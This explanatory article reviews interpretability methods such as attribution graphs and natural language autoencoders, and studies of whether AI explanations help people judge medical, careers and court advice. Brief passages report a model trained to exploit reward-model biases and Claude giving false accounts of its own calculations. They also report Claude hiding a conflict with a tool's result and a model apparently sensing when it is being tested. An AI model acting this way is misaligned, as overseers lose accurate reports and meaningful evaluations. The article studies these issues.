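In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features were active for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the answer, replacing them should not have produced the capital of California.

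But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model apparently reasoned in two steps and used a memorized shortcut at the same time. "Because Dallas is in Texas" is therefore a true but incomplete explanation of the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a recommendation from a version of the model that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores models' answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model replied "Chocolate". The graph showed that features for getting a high score contributed only weakly. Most of the contribution came from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, which training had connected directly to chocolate. Yet when the researchers reduced the weak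 features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables". A list of causes ranked by strength would have put those features near the bottom, although changing them was enough to change the recommendation.

Tracing can also show that a model's explanation of its own answer is false. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer, which a reader would have taken for a real calculation.

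### What the map leaves out

These examples were successes, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they saw only a small fraction of what the model did. One reason is that the substitute model doesn't match the original exactly. The researchers add the difference to the graph as "error nodes", which influence other parts of the graph but are unlabeled because nobody knows what they stand for.

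The early graphs also did not explain why the model drew on particular earlier words as it wrote. For Lena, such a graph might show that "biology" in her message promoted "nursing", but not why the model drew on that word rather than "shop". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to add this explanation to the graphs.

A more serious worry is that the substitute may reach the right answer by a different route from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* applied Lindsey and colleagues' type of substitute to a toy model whose workings were fully known. The substitute sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the same behaviour but the wrong explanation. The training penalty that makes graphs readable by keeping most features inactive can encourage this. The California swap is good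 evidence for the route through Texas, but the direct connection from Dallas to Austin could be partly a product of the substitute.

Which features a tool finds may depend on chance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that sparse autoencoders, another tool for splitting activations into features, learn mostly different features when their training starts from different random numbers. The paper reports the same test on transcoders, the kind of substitute used for attribution graphs. In most set-ups, more than half of the features that appeared in both training runs closely matched single units of the original network. Making the transcoders larger added few features that appeared in both runs.

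*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports a further weakness in graphs built from a common type of sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. For example, suppose it keeps the top two of three features, whose scores are 10, 6 and 5.9. Switching off an earlier feature lowers the second score from 6 to 5.8. The second feature then loses its place and falls to zero, while the third rises from zero to 5.9. A standard graph predicts only the small drop from 6 to 5.8.

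Switching off one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of layers. Li corrects for this by making the selection again after each predicted change. In one small model, this cut the typical error in predicting the features from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But the revised predictions were worse than the standard ones at forecasting how the model's choice of verb form would change. All the models were tiny, so the rates may not apply to a chatbot, but the verb-form result shows that a more accurate account of the features doesn't necessarily explain the answer better.

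Graphs also vary with the wording of the prompt. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) altered the prompts given to three small open models and measured how the activity of each feature changed. Even the steadiest features changed by 41% on average, compared with 122% for features picked at random. An explanation traced from one version of Lena's message may not hold if she asks the same thing in other words.

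### The labour behind one graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can often spot the key parts of a graph within ten minutes and grasp the overall picture in one to two hours, although testing that picture can take longer. Each graph explains the choice of one word, or part of a word. If the chatbot's reply to Lena ran to 300 words, tracing them all would take at least 300 to 600 hours. An engineer would sensibly trace only "nursing", but that would leave the rest of the reply unexamined, including the reasons it gives Lena.

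Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), GPT-5 mini described the features in a graph and sorted them into groups, for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. It found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, but on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture how the model does sums. Patel and colleagues then ran the system on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, automatically picked the ten most promising graphs, and found two of them interesting. They used a single small model, and the capitals questions are unusually easy to trace because each has one known middle step, whereas nobody knows in advance what the middle steps between Lena's message and "nursing" should be.

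In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process and applied it to advice. They studied an open model with 8 billion parameters that gave harmful medical advice in response to a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training. Their software found groups of units responsible for the advice, and adjusting those groups changed the model's behaviour. The software also measures how much each group contributes to each of the most likely next words. An engineer could use those measurements to compare "nursing" with "teaching", the comparison Lena cares about.

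### Translating activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer Anthropic method that describes a model's activations in words, without building a map. An activation here is the whole list of numbers at one layer for one word. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short passages describing it. The second copy, the reconstructor, uses only this description to estimate the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

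The researchers measure success by the share of variation recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

For example, suppose the average activation is (0, 0), the real activation is (3, 4) and the reconstructor produces (2, 2). Guessing the average gives an error of 3² + 4² = 25. The reconstruction gives an error of 1² + 2² = 5, so the description has recovered 1 − 5/25 = 0.8 of the variation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the researchers average the errors over many activations.

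The two copies could do just as well on this measure with a private code as with readable English, so the researchers first train both on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalize the verbalizer for straying from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone brings the share to about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

To test whether the descriptions are related to the model's behaviour, the researchers edited one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time,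 the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The method was most useful in investigating why an early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that hinted at it. The only obvious clue came later, when the user mentioned vodka. The researchers changed this to champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. They then suspected the training examples, and found some in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. This is a rare case of researchers tracing an answer back through the model to the training examples that caused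 it.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. For the couplet, one included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than names or quotations, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. More training didn't make the made-up details less frequent. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning as easily.

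### Identifying a state without explaining it

In October 2026 the philosophers Šekrst and Geld objected, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that the training rewards the wrong thing. They argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly saying what the activation does. In their example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. If the reconstructor recovered exactly Texas from each, both would get a perfect score, but only the first explains how Texas came into the answer.

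A false claim can also go undetected. Suppose the verbalizer describes an activation from Lena's conversation as "a shop worker asking about careers; the model is ruling out jobs that need a degree". The reconstructor can probably rebuild most of the activation from the first half. If the second half were replaced with a false claim that the model was favouring jobs with many vacancies, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed numbers, and would not fall just because the claim was false.

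Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some supporting evidence. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it. They also note that false claims close to the subject affected the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, which suggests that the score reflects closeness to the right topic rather than accuracy.

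A better defence is that Anthropic's researchers didn't rely on the score. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that another method supported the finding in every case study. The training records confirmed the suspicion about Russian, and changing the model's activations confirmed the planned rhyme. In another case, a calculation tool gave Claude the wrong result, 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

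The defence fails where no second method is available. Anthropic wants to use the descriptions to find out whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the descriptions pointed to such suspicion in 16% of the runs of one coding test, although the model never mentioned it, and in under 1% of real conversations. The rate also fell, or at least didn't rise, when researchers made test questions more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they argue that it might be responding to artificial wording and that calling it a suspicion goes beyond the evidence.

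This objection applies less to careers advice, because someone can test most of the claims. If the chatbot is described as ruling out jobs that need a degree, Lena's adviser can add a degree to her message and count the replies again. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the identifying and explaining parts of each description separately, testing a sample of the explanations by changing the model, and requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. By that standard, an untested description might be enough to suggest what to check about Lena's nursing advice, but not to justify a treatment.

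### What an adviser can use today

Both methods need the model's activations, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't give to customers. Outsiders can use the methods on open models. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, produces attribution graphs for models that already have a trained substitute. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lists versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with at most 4 billion parameters among the models it supports. Several groups have reproduced many of the original findings this way and found the same gaps. Anthropic has also released its code and some trained autoencoders for open models. An adviser could therefore use one of these tools to study how an open model handles Lena's message, but would learn only about that model. Her chatbot may handle the message quite differently.

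A careers service that runs its own open model is in a better position. If someone has already trained an autoencoder for that model, the service pays only to use it. Otherwise it must train one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to do this for a model with 27 billion parameters, not counting the initial training on summaries. Reading the output is laborious too. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each token it examines, so examining every token in a 600-token conversation would produce about 300,000 tokens, enough to fill two or three novels. The service would have to choose a few words to examine and have another model summarize the results.

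The field is also not ready to certify such explanations. Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 survey that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that outside tests miss. They list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this research. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe. An adviser should be just as cautious if a company says it looked inside its chatbot and found no sign of bias.

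Even in the best case, Lena would need someone to explain the result. Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company traces the word "nursing" and finds that features connected with her aunt, the ward sister, raised its probability far more than that of "teaching", and that suppressing those features makes "teaching" the likelier word. Lena couldn't interpret the graph, but the engineer could tell her, "Your aunt's opinion made the chatbot favour nursing over teaching." She could then ask again without mentioning her aunt. The engineer should also mention any part that chance played, because the graph can show only why "nursing" was likely.

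Her adviser could have reached much the same conclusion at little expense by deleting the aunt from the message and counting replies on the chatbot Lena used. Looking inside the model is more valuable when the cause isn't in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions mention things a model has inferred about the user, such as gender or occupation, and in the Russian case it had inferred a native language. If the chatbot had wrongly concluded from Lena's phrasing that English was her second language, and had steered her away from office work for that reason, she and her adviser probably wouldn't guess it, but a description could alert them. They would still need to add her first language to the message and count again, because a model can represent a fact about someone without using it in its advice.

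## Whether explanations help people judge advice

If an engineer tells Lena that the chatbot recommended nursing because of her aunt's opinion, Lena still has to decide whether to take the advice. The explanation helps if it makes her more likely to follow good advice and to reject bad advice. But it might only make her trust the chatbot more, and then she would follow good and bad advice alike. To find out which happens, researchers have to include some advice they know is wrong, and not all of them do.

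### Two kinds of mistake

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, but people also reject advice that is right. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes an experiment in which UK general practitioners saw a computer's estimate of a patient's cancer risk. They changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26% of the time but changed their decision only 3% of the time, even though the changed decisions fitted clinical guidelines better.

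An explanation can reduce one of these mistakes and increase the other. Take 100 clients of Lena's adviser, each wondering whether to accept a recommendation. In this invented example, the tool is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20:

| What clients see | Follow right advice (of 80) | Reject wrong advice (of 20) | Good choices (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Score and explanation | 72 | 4 | 76 |

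With the explanation, two more clients choose well overall, even though 16 of the 20 clients with wrong advice now follow it, up from 10. The explanation makes clients more likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, which helps only because the tool is usually right. If *p* is the share of clients the tool is right about, the explanation raises average accuracy by 0.1*p* through right advice and lowers it by 0.3(1 − *p*) through wrong advice. These effects cancel out at *p* = 0.75. If the tool were right only half the time, the same explanation would cut the number of good choices from 65 to 55.

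An experiment that uses only correct advice can't show whether explanations help people notice wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement in accuracy, but the researchers acknowledge that participants saw only correct advice, so following all of it blindly would also have improved their accuracy. Other experiments mainly measure opinions. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians received advice on ordering blood before an operation, with one of three kinds of explanation, and the researchers compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. Clinicians can rate a system highly on all four and still miss its mistakes.

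### Heat maps that revealed the fault

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians who can review a model's logic catch its errors. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

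The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed that by the following numbers of percentage points:

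| What clinicians saw | Ordinary model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions had lowered the clinicians' performance by 11 points. Heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The plausible range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may help a little, but even with a gain of 7.2 points the clinicians would have done worse than with no AI.

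The heat maps apparently did show what the biased models were using. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. On the X-ray of a patient who didn't have pneumonia, the heat map highlighted bones, whose density indicates age, and nothing relevant in the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To use the heat map, they had to realize that the coloured bones meant the model was guessing from age. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

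Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review that describes this study, rated only eight of the papers it covered (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

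### Fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Most people find a written explanation easier to read than a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared the two. In the study, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and said whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without the help of an AI model, which classified ten of the 12 correctly.

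Everyone saw the model's predictions, but the researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group got only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The others got a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI:

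| Help given | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall average but did the most harm when the AI was wrong. This harm is hard to see in the overall average because right predictions count five times as much as wrong ones. If the model had been right about only half the photographs and people had reacted the same way, written explanations would have lowered their accuracy by almost 4 points, compared with 3 for the prediction alone. The additional harm from written explanations is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin, while the four overall averages do not differ significantly.

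The participants read justifications. A separate network made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to support it. When the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A layperson can see from the photograph that this is roughly true, but can't tell how much asymmetry is normal. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A chatbot that explains its own advice may be no safer, since the reasons it gives can also differ from what actually produced the advice.

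Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues found what seemed an even larger effect, but the differences in how often people caught a model's mistakes across the four kinds of help they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people caught 16.2% of mistakes when the model gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a number for how likely it was to be right. The first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". Because of the missed significance, the researchers dropped that phrase in a revision posted in August 2026, and they now conclude that no single kind of help works everywhere. Xu and colleagues' result is firmer evidence that fluent explanations can increase over-reliance, at least among people who can't judge what they are reading.

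### Are doctors harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin disease in each photograph instead of choosing between two answers. Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

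That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. It could do much more harm in Jabbour's study, where clinicians started at 73.0%.

Xu and colleagues tried to rule out task difficulty as an explanation by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who were more deferential than the doctors. But the researchers counted participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong about only two or three photographs per person, a student who knew little dermatology could easily get all of those wrong without deferring to the AI.

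A trial in Lahore suggests that doctors do over-rely on AI when they have something to lose. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes how Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. The physicians then worked through six written cases with an AI's suggestions available. Those who had only accurate suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing results from a muscle test that the physicians had never seen. Nobody in the trial was shown the wrong diagnoses without such reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed to the lower scores.

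Other experiments with specialists have had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone. The others got one of three kinds of help from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

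The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them recognize when the model was wrong. Their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's diagnosis only partly support this:

| Form of help | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
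|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

(The ranges appear because the researchers counted diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations separately. For the list of five, they counted only its top diagnosis.)

Radiologists rejected wrong advice far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five, but not more often than with the bare diagnosis. Any advantage over the bare diagnosis came from cases where the advice was right. Part of it came from better advice rather than from how people read explanations, because GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, instead of 75%. That difference could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Some advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for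 this statistically, but they found no significant gain on the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

That design may explain why written reasons seemed to help the radiologists but not Xu's primary care doctors. The primary care doctors gained least from them, although the difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues added their explanations to predictions that were already fixed, so the explanations could not improve the advice. The radiologists were also working in their own field.

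A German-led group tested whether explanations help dermatologists diagnose melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reported that explanations closely matching the ones clinicians give significantly raised trust and confidence, but not accuracy. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a significant gain in accuracy. It reports that its 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, and that the gain didn't depend on their experience. This is the clearest evidence that explanations can improve experts' judgement, but the gain is an average over right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether over-reliance fell.

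### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Whether people use an explanation to check advice depends partly on the effort involved. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as at least partly "a strategic choice", in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If a wrong choice would waste 100 hours of Lena's coursework, and the tool is wrong one time in five, a perfect check would save her 20 hours on average. It makes sense for her to trust the tool if checking means following a nurse around for a 40-hour week, but to check if an explanation lets her do the same check in two hours.

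The experiments in that paper fit this account. On hard tasks, people who saw explanations used them and followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the prediction. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied on the AI more. A cash bonus for doing the task properly reduced over-reliance. People also gave up money to get an AI's help with a harder task or to use an AI with clearer explanations.

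The account also makes sense of much of the conflict between the medical studies. A clinician given a heat map still has to read the X-ray, and has to interpret the colours as well. Xu's laypeople couldn't check a claim about asymmetry without learning dermatology, but a dermatologist who is told which features of a mole suggest cancer can look for them straight away. Lena can check the explanation "the score depends on your being free for night shifts" in ten minutes, but she has no way to check "your profile resembles that of successful nurses".

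Even an easy check helps only if people make it. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation if the AI's estimate of a patient's risk differed sharply from their own, but probably not if the two agreed. This saves time, but if the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake, the clinician probably won't check the AI's reasons.

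The clinician in that interview had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues varied the order and found that in most groups, more participants deferred fully to the AI when they saw its advice first. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was among doctors who saw written explanations. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses and late ones made little difference. Both findings can be true because early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong, so early advice from a mostly accurate system will raise average accuracy. In Xu's study, the order made no difference to final accuracy. An adviser who wants to catch the tool's mistakes should still write down which occupations seem to suit Lena before looking at the scores.

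### What patients and careers clients want

People don't necessarily prefer the explanations that help them most. The radiologists in Spitzer's study found the different forms of help about equally useful, although the radiologists' accuracy differed considerably from one form to another. That should make advisers cautious about studies that measure which explanations people prefer.

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the recommendation, such as a lower blood pressure. The review of medical imaging studies describes a similar preference among 118 non-experts, who rated counterfactuals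 above two kinds of feature attribution for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, a patient's satisfaction with an explanation is not evidence that the patient could tell whether the recommendation was right.

The closest evidence to Lena's situation comes from Finland. Gedrimiene, Celik and colleagues (2023), in *Transparency and Trustworthiness in User Intentions to Follow Career Recommendations*, surveyed 106 users of a careers guidance tool that recommends study programmes and institutions. They rated the tool as trustworthy but not transparent. Accuracy predicted their intention to follow a recommendation better than understanding where it came from did. Age also affected how they judged transparency.

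The researchers recommend that developers concentrate on accuracy, which is sound advice if they mean measured accuracy. But users who haven't started a course can't know whether it will suit them, so their ratings presumably reflect whether the recommendation felt right. A tool could earn high ratings by recommending what people already had in mind. Lena had never thought of nursing, so that recommendation might feel inaccurate to her even if nursing suited her. The survey also recorded intentions, and a correlation can't show that better explanations would not have changed them. Still, the survey suggests that an adviser shouldn't expect clients to withhold trust just because nobody has explained a recommendation.

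### Fewer appeals against court rulings

An explanation can also affect whether people challenge a decision that goes against them. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

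On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a description of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached its recommendation. Participants who got explanations felt that the process was fairer and, above all, that the court respected them. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

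This effect has some benefits. People who feel respected find it easier to bear losing a case, and an appeal against a sound ruling can waste months and a great deal of money. But courts also find their mistakes through appeals. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between the value of contesting a ruling to correct errors and its value in respecting the person's dignity. The Dublin explanations evidently made people feel respected. If they also discouraged people with good grounds from appealing, they made errors harder to correct.

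The description of how the AI worked had the most worrying effect. It contained nothing about why the ruling had gone against that participant, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 of a point, almost as much as the 0.93 for the account of the recommendation. Participants can't have learned from a general description whether their own ruling was right, although people may reasonably trust a system more once they know how it works. In the nH Predict lawsuit, the families say that very few patients appealed but most of those who did won. Explanations that persuaded more patients to accept a refusal would have saved the insurer money and left some people without care they were entitled to.

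On present evidence, the drop in appeals is more of a risk than a benefit, because the reported figures don't separate sound rulings from mistaken ones. The figures also come from imagined cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice*, a review published in July 2026, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them.

A better experiment would give half the participants a ruling containing a mistake that the explanation reveals, such as someone else's income figure. If explanations help people judge rulings, they should make those participants more likely to appeal and the others less likely.

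## What professional codes require of advisers who use AI

Explanations don't reliably help clients to spot bad advice, so clients can't be the only check on it, and it matters what the professions demand of the adviser. Lena's adviser might owe her four different things:

1. To say that an AI system played a part: "A computer program scored these occupations for you."
2. To explain in general how the system works: "It learned from the records of former clients who went into each occupation."
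3. To explain this recommendation: "You scored 90 for nursing mainly because you want to work with people and accept shifts."
4. To be able to defend the advice personally: "I think nursing would suit you, and these are my reasons."

The adviser can tell Lena that a program scored her, and roughly how such programs learn, without knowing anything about her score of 90. The adviser can also argue for nursing without having opened the tool. The adviser needs a faithful explanation only to tell her why she scored 90, which is the part professional codes cover least.

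### What American doctors have asked for

In June 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, adopted wording through its House of Delegates that explainable tools with safety and efficacy data "should be the expected form" of clinical AI (Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*). Exceptions should be rare and justified, and they still need safety and efficacy data.

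A tool counts as explainable only if it explains how it arrived at its output in a way that is "interpretable and actionable by a qualified human". An independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical specialty society, should judge whether a tool meets this standard, not its developer. The delegates also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding an explanation from patients.

An explanation also does not replace other evidence, such as randomized trials. The pneumonia model's asthma rule was easy to read but still dangerous. A trial measures whether patients do better when doctors follow a tool, which an explanation of the tool's reasoning cannot show.

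In the policy's definition, "interpretable" and "actionable" correspond to the earlier tests, understandable and usable. GPT-4V's reasons for the wrong melanoma predictions would meet both, because they were easy to read and to act on. The phrase "how it arrived at its output" implies that the explanation should also be faithful, but the policy gives the independent judge no way to check that.

The policy is also written more for the doctor's benefit than the patient's. According to the AMA, the report behind it warned that an unexplainable tool takes the clinician's training out of the decision. The clinician may feel compelled to act on information without knowing its source or being able to assess it. A patient gains from the explanation only if the doctor passes it on, and the adopted points include no instruction to do so.

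When AI affects a medical decision, an older AMA policy calls for disclosure "to both physicians and/or patients". The "and/or" could allow a hospital to tell the doctor and nobody else. The policy is firmer about patients who deal with an AI system directly, who should be told so at the start. Gold (2026) reprints the policy in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, as an appendix to a proposal that hospital doctors meet regularly to review every case in which AI made a recommendation.

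The same policy lists what developers should disclose to the doctor or hospital before a purchase, including the intended patients, the known limitations, the source of the training data and the evidence that the tool works. These disclosures explain the tool thoroughly in general terms, but they go to the buyer. For defending the advice, the policy calls for a "qualified human", defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, at set points in any decision that AI influences.

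Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA's delegates added in June 2026 that doctors using AI for clinical decisions should have enough information to decide soundly. "Depending on the tool", this may include how strong the medical evidence is and where the data came from. The AMA also promised to work on standards for this with specialty societies, regulators and developers, so the wording leaves much open for now.

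The delegates were far more specific about insurers. When an insurer uses an AI tool in refusing or cutting cover, the AMA wants the doctor and the patient to have a legal right to "the specific clinical logic", the evidence behind it and the tool's version history. It also wants audits at least once a year. The older policy already called on insurers to publish their approval, denial and appeal rates, and never to base decisions on algorithms developed on "similar" patients. That description fits nH Predict's method fairly well, although UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions.

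A patient would therefore be entitled to more explanation when an insurer refuses a treatment than when a doctor recommends one. European law makes much the same distinction between decisions and advice. The distinction makes some sense because a patient can turn down a recommendation, but a patient who accepts a bad one may be harmed as badly as one who is refused treatment.

AMA policies of this kind don't bind anyone by themselves. They commit the association to campaign for something, and they mostly concern what developers, hospitals and insurers should do. Doctors' own conduct falls under the AMA's Code of Medical Ethics. Its opinion on informed consent requires a doctor to tell the patient the diagnosis, the purpose of the recommended treatment, and the risks and benefits of the options, including doing nothing. A doctor could do all of that without mentioning that an AI system suggested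 the treatment.

### The FDA's independent-review test

US law gives developers a practical reason to explain their tools to doctors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
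- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations and doesn't replace the professional's judgement.
- It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

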